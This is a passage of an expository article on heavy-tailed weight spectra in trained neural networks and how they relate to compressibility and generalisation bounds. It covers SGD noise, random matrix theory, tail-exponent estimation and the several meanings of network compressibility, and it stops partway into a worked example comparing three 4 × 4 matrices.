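# Heavy-tailed weight matrices, network compressibility and generalisation

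## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A trained neural network consists mostly of matrices of numbers, called weights. In many networks these matrices are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few of their entries or singular values are far larger than the rest. Researchers have connected this pattern to the old puzzle of why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new examples. They argue that heavy tails make a network compressible, since most of its weights contribute little, and that a network with a short description cannot hold much that is specific to its training data. Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues (2021) set out the whole argument in *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Most other work supplies or disputes a single step.

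### Weights and training

A fully connected network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function φ, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network of L layers computes

f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} φ(… φ(W_1 x))).

A classifier outputs one number for each class and predicts the class with the largest number. The entry in row i and column j of W sets how strongly the layer's jth input affects its ith output. A layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs has about 4.2 million such entries.

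Training starts from random weights and changes them to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step SGD picks a random batch of b training examples, computes the average gradient of the loss on them (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the weights a little the other way:

w ← w − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), with the sum over the examples i in the batch.

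The batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient on all the data. A smaller batch size b makes the estimate noisier, and a larger learning rate η lengthens each noisy step, so the ratio η/b roughly controls the noise in training. One explanation for heavy tails starts with this noise.

The training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. The test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training, and it estimates the error on new data. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error. A poor network can have a small gap. A ten-class classifier that guesses at random, for example, is wrong 90% of the time on both kinds of data, so its gap is zero. For this reason *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses "good generalization" only for a small gap together with a low training error.

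### Why counting parameters does not explain the gap

Classical theory bounds the gap using the size of the class of functions that training chooses from. For a finite class of N functions and n independent training examples, with high probability every function in the class has a gap of at most about √(ln N / (2n)). The bound grows with N because a larger class is more likely to contain a function that fits the training data by luck. A network with q weights, each limited to r possible values, belongs to a class of r^q functions, so ln N = q ln r and the bound grows with the number of weights.

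This limit is useless for real networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training images in ten classes. The network had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every image. Even if each weight could take only two values, the formula would allow a gap of 338%. A bound that allows an error of 100% or more rules nothing out and is called *vacuous*.

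A simple experiment by Zhang and colleagues ruled out many of the cleverer ways to measure the class. They trained the same architecture twice with the same settings, once on the true labels and once after replacing every label with a random one. Both networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On test images, the first was right 85.75% of the time and the second 9.78%, which is chance. The gaps between training and test accuracy were therefore about 14 and 90 percentage points. Any quantity that depends on the architecture alone has the same value for both networks, so it cannot explain this difference. This rules out the two standard measures of a class's richness, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, at least when they are applied to everything the architecture can represent.

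*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* argues against the reply that training confines itself to a small, simple part of the class. If the effective class were simple, the gap between training and test error would have to be small for random labels too. Test error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would also have to be high, but it is practically zero. Explicit regularisation, meaning penalties and similar devices that discourage complicated solutions, does not fully explain the small gap on real labels either. Zhang and colleagues found that it often helps, but that networks can have a small gap without it and can still fit random labels when it is used.

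The remaining option is to examine the particular weights that training found. The network that learned the true labels may be simpler in some way than the one that learned random labels, although both come from the same enormous class. Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this removes the puzzle altogether, because decades-old theories already allow for a huge class combined with a preference for its simple members. On that view, the open question is which property of the trained weights makes them simple, and heavy tails are one candidate.

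The puzzle in this form applies to networks that fit their training data perfectly, as image classifiers often do. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* that large language models often have too few parameters for their data and never reach zero loss. An explanation that works for networks with a perfect fit may not apply to these models.

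### Singular values and the spectrum

The entries of a matrix are one way to describe it. Its singular values are another, and they record how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Take the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Multiplying its transpose by W gives

WᵀW = the matrix with rows (25, 20) and (20, 25).

The eigenvalues of WᵀW are 45 and 5. From here on, the *spectrum* of W means these eigenvalues. The singular values of W are their square roots, about 6.71 and 2.24. W turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse whose half-axes have these lengths.

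The spectrum also gives the overall size of the matrix, because the eigenvalues add up to the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries. Here 9 + 16 + 25 = 45 + 5 = 50, and one direction accounts for 90% of the total. Dividing the total by the largest eigenvalue gives the *stable rank*, a count of effective directions, which is 50/45 ≈ 1.1 even though the matrix has two directions.

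### What a heavy tail is

The tail of a distribution describes how often very large values turn up. For a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, the chance of exceeding t falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), which is extremely fast. For a power law it falls only as t^(−α):

P(|w| > t) ~ t^(−α).

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The table compares a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 to two power laws that start at t = 1.

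| Chance of exceeding t | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.6% | 0.00006% | about 10⁻²³ |
| Power law, α = 3 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 35% | 8.9% | 3.2% |

The largest of a million independent draws from the Gaussian will be around 5. The largest of a million from the power law with α = 1.5 will be of the order of 10,000, although half of the draws lie below 1.6. That is as large as several thousand ordinary draws added together.

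With a power-law tail, the average of |w|^p is finite only when p is below the tail index α, so the variance is infinite when α is less than 2. Definitions of "heavy-tailed" differ. Barsbey and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed only if it has a power law with α below 2. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, use the term for any tail that falls more slowly than every exponential, which includes distributions with finite variance and some that follow no power law. A theorem about heavy tails in the narrow sense may therefore not apply to a matrix that is heavy-tailed in the broad sense.

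### Pruning and low-rank approximation

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method, in which one trains the network, scores each weight, removes those with the lowest scores, and often trains a little more to recover lost accuracy. Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters instead of single weights. According to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), this suits current hardware better, but removing single weights generally preserves more accuracy for the same number of weights removed.

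Low-rank approximation by singular value truncation keeps a matrix's largest singular values, with their directions, and sets the others to zero. No other matrix of the same rank is closer to the original in Frobenius norm. This can save storage because a matrix with h rows, h columns and rank r is the product of two thin matrices with 2hr entries in total. For h = 1,000 and r = 50, the thin matrices have 100,000 entries, compared with a million in the full matrix. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) uses this factorisation in its proofs.

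The small matrix above shows how the two methods differ. Magnitude pruning that keeps two of the four entries removes the 3. The relative compression error, which is the norm of the removed part divided by the norm of the original, is 3/√50, or 42%. Truncation that keeps one of the two singular values gives a matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and the error is √(5/50), or 32%. The truncated matrix has no zeros, but it is simple because its two rows are proportional, which a method based only on finding small entries would miss.

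### The three premises

With these terms in place, the argument takes the following form.

1. Training produces heavy-tailed weight matrices.
2. Heavy tails make a network compressible.
3. A compressible network has a small generalisation gap.

Premise 1 is about trained networks, so the direct way to support it is to measure them. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, examined the spectra of well-known image networks and fitted power laws to them. Such fits led to heavy-tailed self-regularisation (HT-SR), the empirical theory that good training gives weight matrices power-law spectra whose exponent tracks the model's quality. These measurements hold for the networks examined and depend on how well a power law fits. Researchers also dispute whether a model's quality can be read from its spectra. Wilson and colleagues, who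 work on HT-SR themselves, concede that its measures "lack a rigorous statistical justification", and Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, reject them outright.

Premise 1 could also rest on a theorem about training. Theorists who study SGD noise treat the weights as a random process, changed by each noisy step, and derive the distribution the weights settle into. This is difficult for a real network. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues prove their result for linear regression in which SGD uses each example once, and they use experiments for deep networks.

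The mathematics behind premise 2 comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers a long list of unknowns from fewer measurements than there are unknowns. Recovery works when a few large numbers dominate the list. In *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011) asked which probability distributions produce such lists when the numbers are drawn independently. Applying their answer to a network means assuming that its weights resemble independent draws, which is not guaranteed because SGD adjusts all the weights together. Barsbey and colleagues assume that, in the limit of a very large network, the weights behave like independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, and they leave the proof of that limit to future work. One can also test premise 2 experimentally by pruning networks with heavier and lighter tails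 and comparing how much performance they lose.

Premise 3 has a different kind of support, a bound that limits how large the error on new data can be without predicting it. Compression bounds use the fact that there are few short descriptions, so a network that has one and fits the training data is unlikely to fit it by luck. The guarantee from Arora and colleagues applies to the compressed network, and extending it to the original takes a further step. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) and *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) continue this work with stronger compression.

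The amount of compression that premise 3 needs can be calculated. If pruning left a tenth of the weights in the CIFAR-10 network above, and each remaining weight took one of only two values, the counting formula would still allow a gap of 107%, even without including the information needed to record which weights survived. A network can therefore be highly compressible by engineering standards and still be far too large for a useful guarantee. Even if the formula gives one network a smaller upper limit than another, its actual gap may not be smaller, so comparing the actual gaps requires measuring them.

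The argument also requires "heavy-tailed" and "compressible" to keep the same meaning across its premises. The heavy tail in premise 1 may be in the spectrum, while the theorem behind premise 2 requires it in the individual weights, and a matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without heavy-tailed weights. Compressed sensing gives a small relative error in the weights, whereas a compression bound needs a short description of a network that still gives nearly the same outputs. Getting from the small error to the bound requires a separate proof, because the effects of small weight changes can grow through many layers.

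## Heavy tails in the weights and heavy tails in the spectrum

The entries of a weight matrix and the eigenvalues in its spectrum each have their own tail exponent, although many papers write α for both.

### Two exponents

The entry tail index α describes individual weights, through P(|w| > t) ~ t^(−α). Theorists often work with a narrower family, the symmetric α-stable laws. These keep their shape under addition: the sum of K independent copies behaves like a single copy multiplied by K^(1/α). Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues define them by the average of e^(itw),

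E[e^(itw)] = exp(−σ^α |t|^α), with 0 < α ≤ 2,

where σ sets the spread. For every α below 2, the tail is a power law with index α and the variance is infinite. At α = 2 the formula gives the Gaussian, which has no heavy tail at all. Stable laws matter because sums of many independent numbers with infinite variance converge to them, just as sums of numbers with finite variance converge to a Gaussian.

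The spectral exponent a describes the density of the large eigenvalues:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−a), for λ_min < λ < λ_max.

Because a describes a density and α describes the probability of exceeding t, the two exponents differ by 1 even for the same list of numbers. If the eigenvalue density falls as λ^(−a), the share of eigenvalues above x falls as x^(−(a−1)). As with α, a smaller a means a heavier tail.

### The random baseline and the phases of HT-SR

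To judge whether a spectrum is unusual, one needs to know what an untrained matrix looks like. Take a matrix with N rows and M columns, where N ≥ M, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean zero and variance σ². Divide WᵀW by N, which rescales the eigenvalues without changing a. As the matrix grows with its shape Q = N/M fixed, the eigenvalues settle into the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which lies entirely between

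λ₋ = σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)².

With σ = 1, the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 4 for a square matrix, and between 0.25 and 2.25 for a matrix with four times as many rows as columns. The baseline has no tail because no eigenvalues lie beyond the upper edge.

Martin and Mahoney compared trained layers with this curve. They retrained LeNet5, a small network from 1998, to recognise handwritten digits. One of its layers has 2,450 rows and 500 columns, and the curve fits most of that layer's 500 eigenvalues, up to about 3.5. A few lie just above that edge, and some clear outliers reach about 25. They found no Marchenko–Pastur curve that fits a layer of AlexNet, a much larger image classifier from 2012, and a power law described the tail better. They arranged such patterns into "5+1 phases" of training, where the extra phase is rank-collapse.

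| Phase | Shape of the spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur curve fits |
| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues lie just above the upper edge |
| Bulk+spikes | A few large eigenvalues stand well clear of the bulk |
| Bulk-decay | The sharp edge dissolves into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | The tail follows a power law |
| Rank-collapse | The matrix loses rank, so many eigenvalues are close to zero |

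Training settings alone can move a network through this sequence. When Martin and Mahoney cut the batch size from 500 to 2 in a miniature AlexNet, the spectra of its fully connected layers changed continuously from random-like to heavy-tailed.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, give the current HT-SR interpretation of a. A layer with a above 5 or 6 is close to random and has learned little. A layer with a between 2 and about 5 or 6 is well trained, with 2 as the ideal. A layer with a below 2 is over-fitted. They treat 2 as a hard limit and the upper limit as a loose one, partly because the upper limit depends on the shape of the matrix. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, seek a theoretical basis for the lower limit in statistical mechanics, where a = 2 would mark a boundary between generalising and over-fitting. Whether a predicts accuracy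 is a separate, empirical question.

### From entries to eigenvalues

If the entries are independent, a heavy tail among them carries over to the largest eigenvalues. Suppose that one entry, w in row i and column j, is far larger than everything else in its row and column. The matrix then sends the unit vector along coordinate j to roughly w times the unit vector along coordinate i. So |w| is nearly a singular value, and w² is nearly an eigenvalue of WᵀW. The tail of w² follows directly:

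P(w² > x) = P(|w| > √x) ~ x^(−α/2).

Differentiating gives a density proportional to x^(−(1 + α/2)), and therefore

a = 1 + α/2.

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007), in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*, proved this for α below 4, assuming the entries have mean zero when α is 2 or more. For α below 2, part of their proof shows that two very large entries almost never share a row, so they do not interfere with each other.

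The limit of 4 comes from comparing the growth of the largest entry with that of the bulk. An n × n matrix has n² entries, the largest of which has a size of order n^(2/α), so its square grows as n^(4/α). The upper edge of the bulk of WᵀW grows only as n, so the squared entry outgrows it when α is below 4. Above 4, even the largest entries are too small to move the top eigenvalue away from the edge. *Eigenvalues and eigenvectors of heavy-tailed sample covariance matrices with general growth rates* (2016) states that the Marchenko–Pastur bulk requires a finite average of w², and that the usual behaviour of the largest eigenvalue requires a finite average of w⁴.

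When α is between 2 and 4, the conversion holds only for the largest eigenvalues. The number of entries whose square exceeds n is about n² · n^(−α/2). For α = 3 this is √n, which corresponds to about 60 of the 4,000 eigenvalues of a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, and that share shrinks as the matrix grows. Martin and Mahoney describe the whole limiting spectrum in this range as a power law. This conflicts with the classical theorem, which Auffinger and colleagues restate, that a finite variance is enough for a Marchenko–Pastur bulk. The bulk itself becomes heavy-tailed only when α is below 2.

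Under this conversion, a runs only from 1 to 3 as α runs from 0 to 4, so independent heavy-tailed entries in a very large matrix cannot produce an exponent between 3 and 6, which HT-SR counts as well trained. Such an exponent must reflect correlations between the weights, the limited size of the matrix, or a tail that is not really a power law. In their compression theory, Barsbey and colleagues use a narrow definition of heavy-tailed weights, α < 2, which corresponds to a < 2. If the weights were independent, the matrices that best suit that theory would be the ones that HT-SR calls over-fitted.

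### One heavy tail without the other

Training correlates the weights, and correlation can produce a large eigenvalue without any large entry. For example, suppose every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix W is +0.1 or −0.1, and each row is either a copy of the first or its negative. The entries all have the same size, so they have no tail, but W has a single non-zero singular value of 100, and WᵀW therefore has an eigenvalue of 10,000.

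The same construction gives a power-law spectrum if we add 50 such matrices with independent random signs and choose their singular values to follow a power law. Random sign patterns of this length are nearly perpendicular, so the sum has nearly the chosen singular values. Each entry is a sum of 50 terms with random signs, so the chance that it exceeds t standard deviations is at most 2e^(−t²/2), which falls as fast as a Gaussian tail.

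Heavy-tailed entries need not produce a heavy-tailed spectrum. Independent entries with α = 5 have a power-law tail, but the spectrum of a large matrix of them ends at the Marchenko–Pastur edge. The identity matrix is a more extreme case, though not a power law. All but 1,000 of the million entries in a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix are zero, while its eigenvalues all equal 1. The entries do still constrain the spectrum, because the largest eigenvalue is always at least as large as the largest squared entry. A very large entry therefore guarantees a very large eigenvalue, but the rest of the spectrum may be just as large.

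In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) cite earlier measurements suggesting that the weight matrices of modern trained networks have spectra that are strongly heavy-tailed but entries that are not. They propose a model for this combination, based on how eigenvalues repel each other.

In an ordinary random matrix, the joint probability density of the eigenvalues contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for each pair. The factor is zero when two eigenvalues coincide, so they keep their distance, which makes the spectrum rigid. The model weakens the repulsion by raising each factor to a small power:

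q(λ₁, …, λ_N) ∝ ∏ᵢ e^(−V(λᵢ)) · ∏_{i<j} |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N).

Here N is the number of eigenvalues, V controls where each one tends to lie, and κ sets the total repulsion. After the model's inversion and rescaling, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution if κ grows without limit as the matrix grows. If κ stays finite, they follow the *High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur* distribution, which has no upper edge.

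The value of κ reflects how freely the eigenvectors can vary. By Hodgkinson and colleagues' estimates, a matrix with no structure has κ = N and a diagonal matrix has κ = 0. For a matrix whose eigenvectors combine those of an m × m and an n × n matrix, κ is about n/m + m/n, which is only 2 when m = n, however large the matrix. Structure therefore weakens the repulsion and fattens the tail. For feature matrices, which record a network's activations or gradients, the model gives

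a = 1 + (κ/2)(1/γ − 1),

where γ is a shape parameter between 0 and 1, provided that the training labels contribute no heavy tail of their own. With γ = 1/2, reducing κ from 6 to 2 lowers a from 4 to 2. The derivation never assumes a heavy tail in the entries.

For weight matrices, the model makes a weaker prediction, that the tail follows a power of λ multiplied by e^(−cλ). Such a tail can resemble a power law over a limited range but eventually falls exponentially, so it is not heavy even by the broad definition of Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues. Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted the model to spectra from a miniature AlexNet, with κ infinite for the first three phases and equal to 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001 for the last three. They chose κ to match each spectrum, so the fits show that weaker repulsion can describe the phases, but not that training weakens the repulsion.

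A rival explanation is that the network inherits its heavy-tailed spectrum from the data. The data probably contribute, since many datasets have power-law spectra. But if the data were the only cause, different architectures trained on the same data should have the same exponent, and Hodgkinson and colleagues point out that they do not.

### How training noise can produce heavy-tailed weights

For heavy tails in the weights themselves, the leading explanation is the noise in SGD. A model with a single weight w shows how it works. The model predicts y from a number x as wx, and its loss on one example is ½(wx − y)². The gradient is x(wx − y), so one SGD step gives

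w_{k+1} = M_k w_k + q_k, with M_k = 1 − η · mean(x²) and q_k = η · mean(xy),

where the means run over the batch. The batch is random, so SGD multiplies the weight by a random number M and then adds another random number q. If M were constant and q Gaussian, w would be Gaussian too. But M varies. On most steps |M| is below 1 and the weight shrinks, while on a few it is above 1 and the weight grows. An unlucky run of growth steps multiplies the weight many times over, even though no single example is extreme.

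This process produces a power law, and its index is easy to find. Suppose that the distribution of w has settled down and that P(|w| > t) ≈ Ct^(−α) for large t. At such sizes q is negligible, so after one more step

P(|Mw| > t) ≈ C t^(−α) · E|M|^α.

The distribution has stopped changing, so this must equal Ct^(−α), which requires

E|M|^α = 1.

For example, let |M| be 2 with probability p and ½ otherwise. For p = 1/5 the equation gives α = 2, since (1/5)·4 + (4/5)·(1/4) = 1. For p = 1/3 it gives α = 1, so more frequent growth steps make the tail heavier.

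This also explains the effect of the learning rate and batch size. A growth step happens when the batch mean of x² exceeds 2/η. A larger η lowers that threshold, and a smaller batch makes the mean more variable. For standard Gaussian inputs and η = 0.5, the mean must exceed 4, which happens in 4.6% of batches of one example but only about 0.002% of batches of ten. With one example per batch, solving E|M|^α = 1 gives α ≈ 4 at η = 0.38, α = 2 at η = 0.67 and α ≈ 1 at η = 1.05.

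Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear regression with d weights and Gaussian inputs of variance σ². The variance of the weights becomes infinite, with α below 2, once η exceeds

η_crit = 2b / (σ²(d + b + 1)),

as long as η is not so large that training diverges. When d is much larger than b, this is close to 2b/(σ²d), so what counts is the ratio η/b. They also proved that α falls as η rises or b shrinks, at least while α is 1 or more.

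Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, extended the mechanism to non-linear models and to training methods including SGD with momentum and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Their result holds when a step shrinks distances on average but has some chance of expanding them, even far from the solution. The data need not be heavy-tailed and can even be bounded.

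The evidence from real networks is less complete. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with η from 0.0001 to 0.1 and b from 1 to 10. In every layer, the estimated α fell as η/b rose. In an 11-layer convolutional network, the pattern was clear in layers 2 to 8, while layers 1, 9 and 10 looked Gaussian. The training method also matters. In their simulated regression, RMSProp, a relative of Adam, gave estimates of α close to 2 almost everywhere.

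The theorem also describes how a weight varies across many training runs at a constant learning rate, whereas compression depends on how the entries vary within one trained matrix. If the noise scales all the weights up and down together, the weights can be heavy-tailed across runs while the entries of each finished matrix look Gaussian. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues address this by treating the weights in a layer as independent, which earlier work supports for two-layer networks of infinite width. Hodgkinson and colleagues are sceptical of the mechanism, arguing that it wrongly predicts heavy tails in the entries instead of the spectrum and that it seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic.

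### Estimating the exponents

Some of this disagreement may come from measurement. To estimate α, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues use the way stable laws add up. Sums of K independent stable numbers are K^(1/α) times as large as single ones, so comparing the two sizes reveals α. With K = 100, sums of Gaussian numbers are 10 times as large, while for α = 1 they are 100 times as large. The formula is

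1/α ≈ (average of log|sum of K weights| − average of log|single weight|) / log K.

The method assumes that the weights are independent and follow a stable law. Positive correlation between the weights, or a nonzero mean, also makes the sums larger and lowers the estimate. A distribution that is merely more peaked than a Gaussian has the same effect. The Laplace law, whose density falls as e^(−|w|), has a finite variance and no power-law tail, but the formula still gives α ≈ 1.78 with K = 100 and only 1.88 with K = 10,000. An estimate a little below 2 is therefore weak evidence of infinite variance. The method also cannot detect power laws with α above 2, because sums of such numbers become Gaussian and the estimate goes to 2.

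To estimate a, researchers often use the Hill estimator. It takes the k largest eigenvalues and compares them with the next one down:

a = 1 + k / Σ ln(λ₍ᵢ₎/λ₍ₖ₊₁₎), with the sum over i = 1 to k,

where λ₍₁₎ is the largest eigenvalue, λ₍₂₎ the next, and so on. If the largest four are 16, 8, 4 and 2, using k = 3 gives a = 1.72 and using k = 2 gives 1.96. The choice of cut-off matters in large matrices too. WeightWatcher, the software that Prakash and Martin use, fits a by maximum likelihood and picks the cut-off at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data. Prakash and Martin warn that too high a cut-off makes a too large. In a network trained on modular addition they met a different problem. The power law covered the whole spectrum, so there was no separate tail to fit reliably.

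A small layer adds statistical error because it has few eigenvalues. If the k eigenvalues in the tail were independent draws, the standard error of a would be about (a − 1)/√k. For a = 3, that is about 0.3 with 50 eigenvalues in the tail and 0.6 with 10. The final layer of a common image classifier for 100 classes has 512 rows and 100 columns, so it has only 100 eigenvalues in all.

The shape of that layer also causes a bias. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, point out that the Marchenko–Pastur distribution narrows as a matrix becomes less square. With σ = 1, it runs from 0.31 to 2.08 for a 512 × 100 matrix and from 0 to 4 for a square one. A narrower spectrum gives a larger fitted a. When they applied the standard method to untrained networks, some layers had much larger exponents than others, although none had learned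 anything. In the final layer, the exponent rose as the network got wider. To correct the bias, they cut each matrix into overlapping blocks of one fixed shape, pool the blocks' eigenvalues, and fit a to the pool. This made the exponents of the untrained layers nearly equal. However, the resulting a describes the blocks and can depend on their size.

The Hill formula returns a number for any list of eigenvalues, so it cannot establish that the tail is a power law, whatever the cut-off or block shape. Hodgkinson and colleagues note that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are Gaussian, can be impossible to tell from a power law in practice. On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, whereas a lognormal curves slowly downwards, so its apparent exponent depends on where one measures it. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.5, the local exponent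 is 1.7 at one standard deviation above the median, 2.3 at two and 3.0 at three. On HT-SR's scale, the same spectrum could therefore appear over-fitted or well trained. A lognormal's moments are all finite, including its variance, so a good power-law fit does not establish the infinite variance that some theorems about heavy tails require.

Prakash and Martin check more directly where a heavy spectrum comes from by randomly shuffling the matrix's entries, which leaves their distribution unchanged but destroys the correlations between them. If the large eigenvalues disappear and a Marchenko–Pastur curve fits, the heavy spectrum came from correlations. If some remain far beyond the curve's edge, either a few entries are extremely large or the mean of all the entries is not zero.

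## What it means to call a network compressible

Researchers use "compressible" for several properties. It can mean that most of a network's weights, or most of its singular values, can be removed with little effect, or that the network fits into a small file. Depending on the measure, compression must leave the weights, the outputs on particular data, or the accuracy nearly unchanged. Description length is an exception because it measures only the size of the compressed network.

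### Measures that preserve the weights

The basic measure comes from compressed sensing. Put the N weights in a list w, keep the k largest in absolute value, and set the rest to zero to get w_k. The relative error of the best k-term approximation is

‖w − w_k‖_q / ‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q = (Σ |wᵢ|^q)^(1/q).

When q = 2, this is the relative compression error of magnitude pruning. Gribonval and colleagues call a list compressible when the error is far below 1 for some k far below N. Since "far below" is not a fixed threshold, a claim of compressibility needs two numbers, the error and the kept fraction κ = k/N.

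Two lists can match on both of those numbers and still differ. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) compares the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1). With q = 1, keeping two entries gives an error of 2/14, or 14%, for both. Keeping only one gives an error of 29% for the first list and 57% for the second.

The same formula works for other lists taken from a matrix. Applied to the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, with q = 2, it gives the error of singular value truncation:

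√(σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …) / ‖W‖_F.

It gives the error of removing whole columns when applied to the column norms. Removing a column disconnects one input node from the layer. A column usually contains some large weights, so the error is at least as high as that of removing the same number of individual weights, smallest first.

The definition of stable rank, ‖W‖_F²/σ₁², does not include an approximation error. Arora and colleagues relate the two with a short argument. If we remove every singular value below δσ₁, each of the r that remain is at least δσ₁, so their squares add up to at least rδ²σ₁². That sum cannot exceed ‖W‖_F², so r is at most the stable rank divided by δ². The removed part multiplies the length of any input by less than δσ₁.

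This guarantee limits the error in the worst single direction, not the total error. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 900 singular values of 1. Its stable rank is 1,000/100 = 10. If we keep only the largest singular value, the discarded part stretches inputs by a factor of at most 1, compared with 10 for the original matrix, yet the relative compression error is √(900/1,000), or 95%. Keeping ten singular values, as the stable rank might suggest, lowers the error only to 94%.

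### Measures that preserve the outputs

None of these measures takes the layer's inputs into account. If compression replaces W with Ŵ, the mean squared change in the layer's output is

E‖Wx − Ŵx‖² = tr((W − Ŵ) H (W − Ŵ)ᵀ), where H = E[xxᵀ].

The mean squared output error equals the squared Frobenius error only if the inputs are uncorrelated and all have a mean square of 1. Consider a row with the weights 3 and 1, whose uncorrelated inputs have mean squares of 1 and 100 respectively. Magnitude pruning would remove the 1, causing an output error of 100, while removing the 3 would cause an error of only 9.

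Whether half of a network's weights can be removed without much harm can depend on the pruning rule. Frantar and Alistarh, in *SparseGPT* (2023), removed half the weights of OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 14.62 to about 17,000 with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. It rose only to 17.46 with their own method, which takes the inputs into account and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Weight Compression for Language Models*, found a similar mismatch between error in the weights and performance. When they added a learned transformation to their compression method, the squared error in the weights rose slightly, but the compressed model's perplexity fell sharply.

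Arora and colleagues compare the outputs of whole networks. A classifier f is (γ, S)-compressible if some classifier g from a chosen simpler class satisfies

|f(x)[y] − g(x)[y]| ≤ γ for every input x in S and every class y,

where S is the training set and f(x)[y] is the output for class y. If the largest output for some input leads the next by more than 2γ, then f and g predict the same class. The definition places no condition on inputs outside S. The value of γ also means little by itself, because doubling every output doubles the differences without changing any prediction.

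Their definition also allows a *helper string*, which is any information fixed before one looks at the training data, such as the network's random initial weights. One can then compress only the change that training made to those weights, and the initial weights do not count towards the size of g.

### Measures that preserve the accuracy

Engineers usually want to know how much they can prune before performance suffers. If f_κ is the network pruned to a kept fraction κ, the measure is

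the smallest κ for which accuracy(f_κ) ≥ accuracy(f) − δ,

where δ is a tolerance such as one percentage point. The result depends on the pruning rule, on the tolerance and on whether one retrains the network afterwards. It also omits how precisely one must store the remaining weights.

Using test accuracy to measure compressibility causes a further problem if the aim is to explain good test performance, because the measure already contains information about the test data. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with *prunability*, the smallest fraction of weights that can be kept without the training loss rising by more than a set proportion, 10% in their experiments. Because the limit is proportional, it is stricter for networks that fit the training data better, since a loss of 0.1 may rise by 0.01 but a loss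 of 0.001 by only 0.0001.

Whether one network counts as simpler than another can also depend on whether we measure the fraction of weights left after pruning or the number left. When Kuhn and colleagues pruned image classifiers of different widths, the wider ones kept a smaller fraction of their weights but a larger number of them.

### Description length

Description length is the number of bits from which a decoder, fixed in advance, can rebuild the network. For a network with k of its N weights remaining and b bits for each, a simple code needs

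log₂ C(N, k) + kb bits,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k weights survive. The first term can dominate. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, keeping a tenth of the weights at one bit each takes about 165,000 bits for the values and 774,000 for the positions. Including the positions raises the gap that the counting formula allows from 107% to 255%.

The size of a compressed network in bits is meaningful only if we also state what the compression must preserve. Otherwise, we could compress any network to a single bit by replacing it with a fixed network. The size also depends on the decoder, so a better code can shorten the description of the same network.

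### An example in which the measures disagree

The following three 4 × 4 matrices all have a Frobenius norm of 4 but differ in other ways. The first is 2I, with 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second, H, has rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The third, J, contains only 1s.

| | 2I | H | J |
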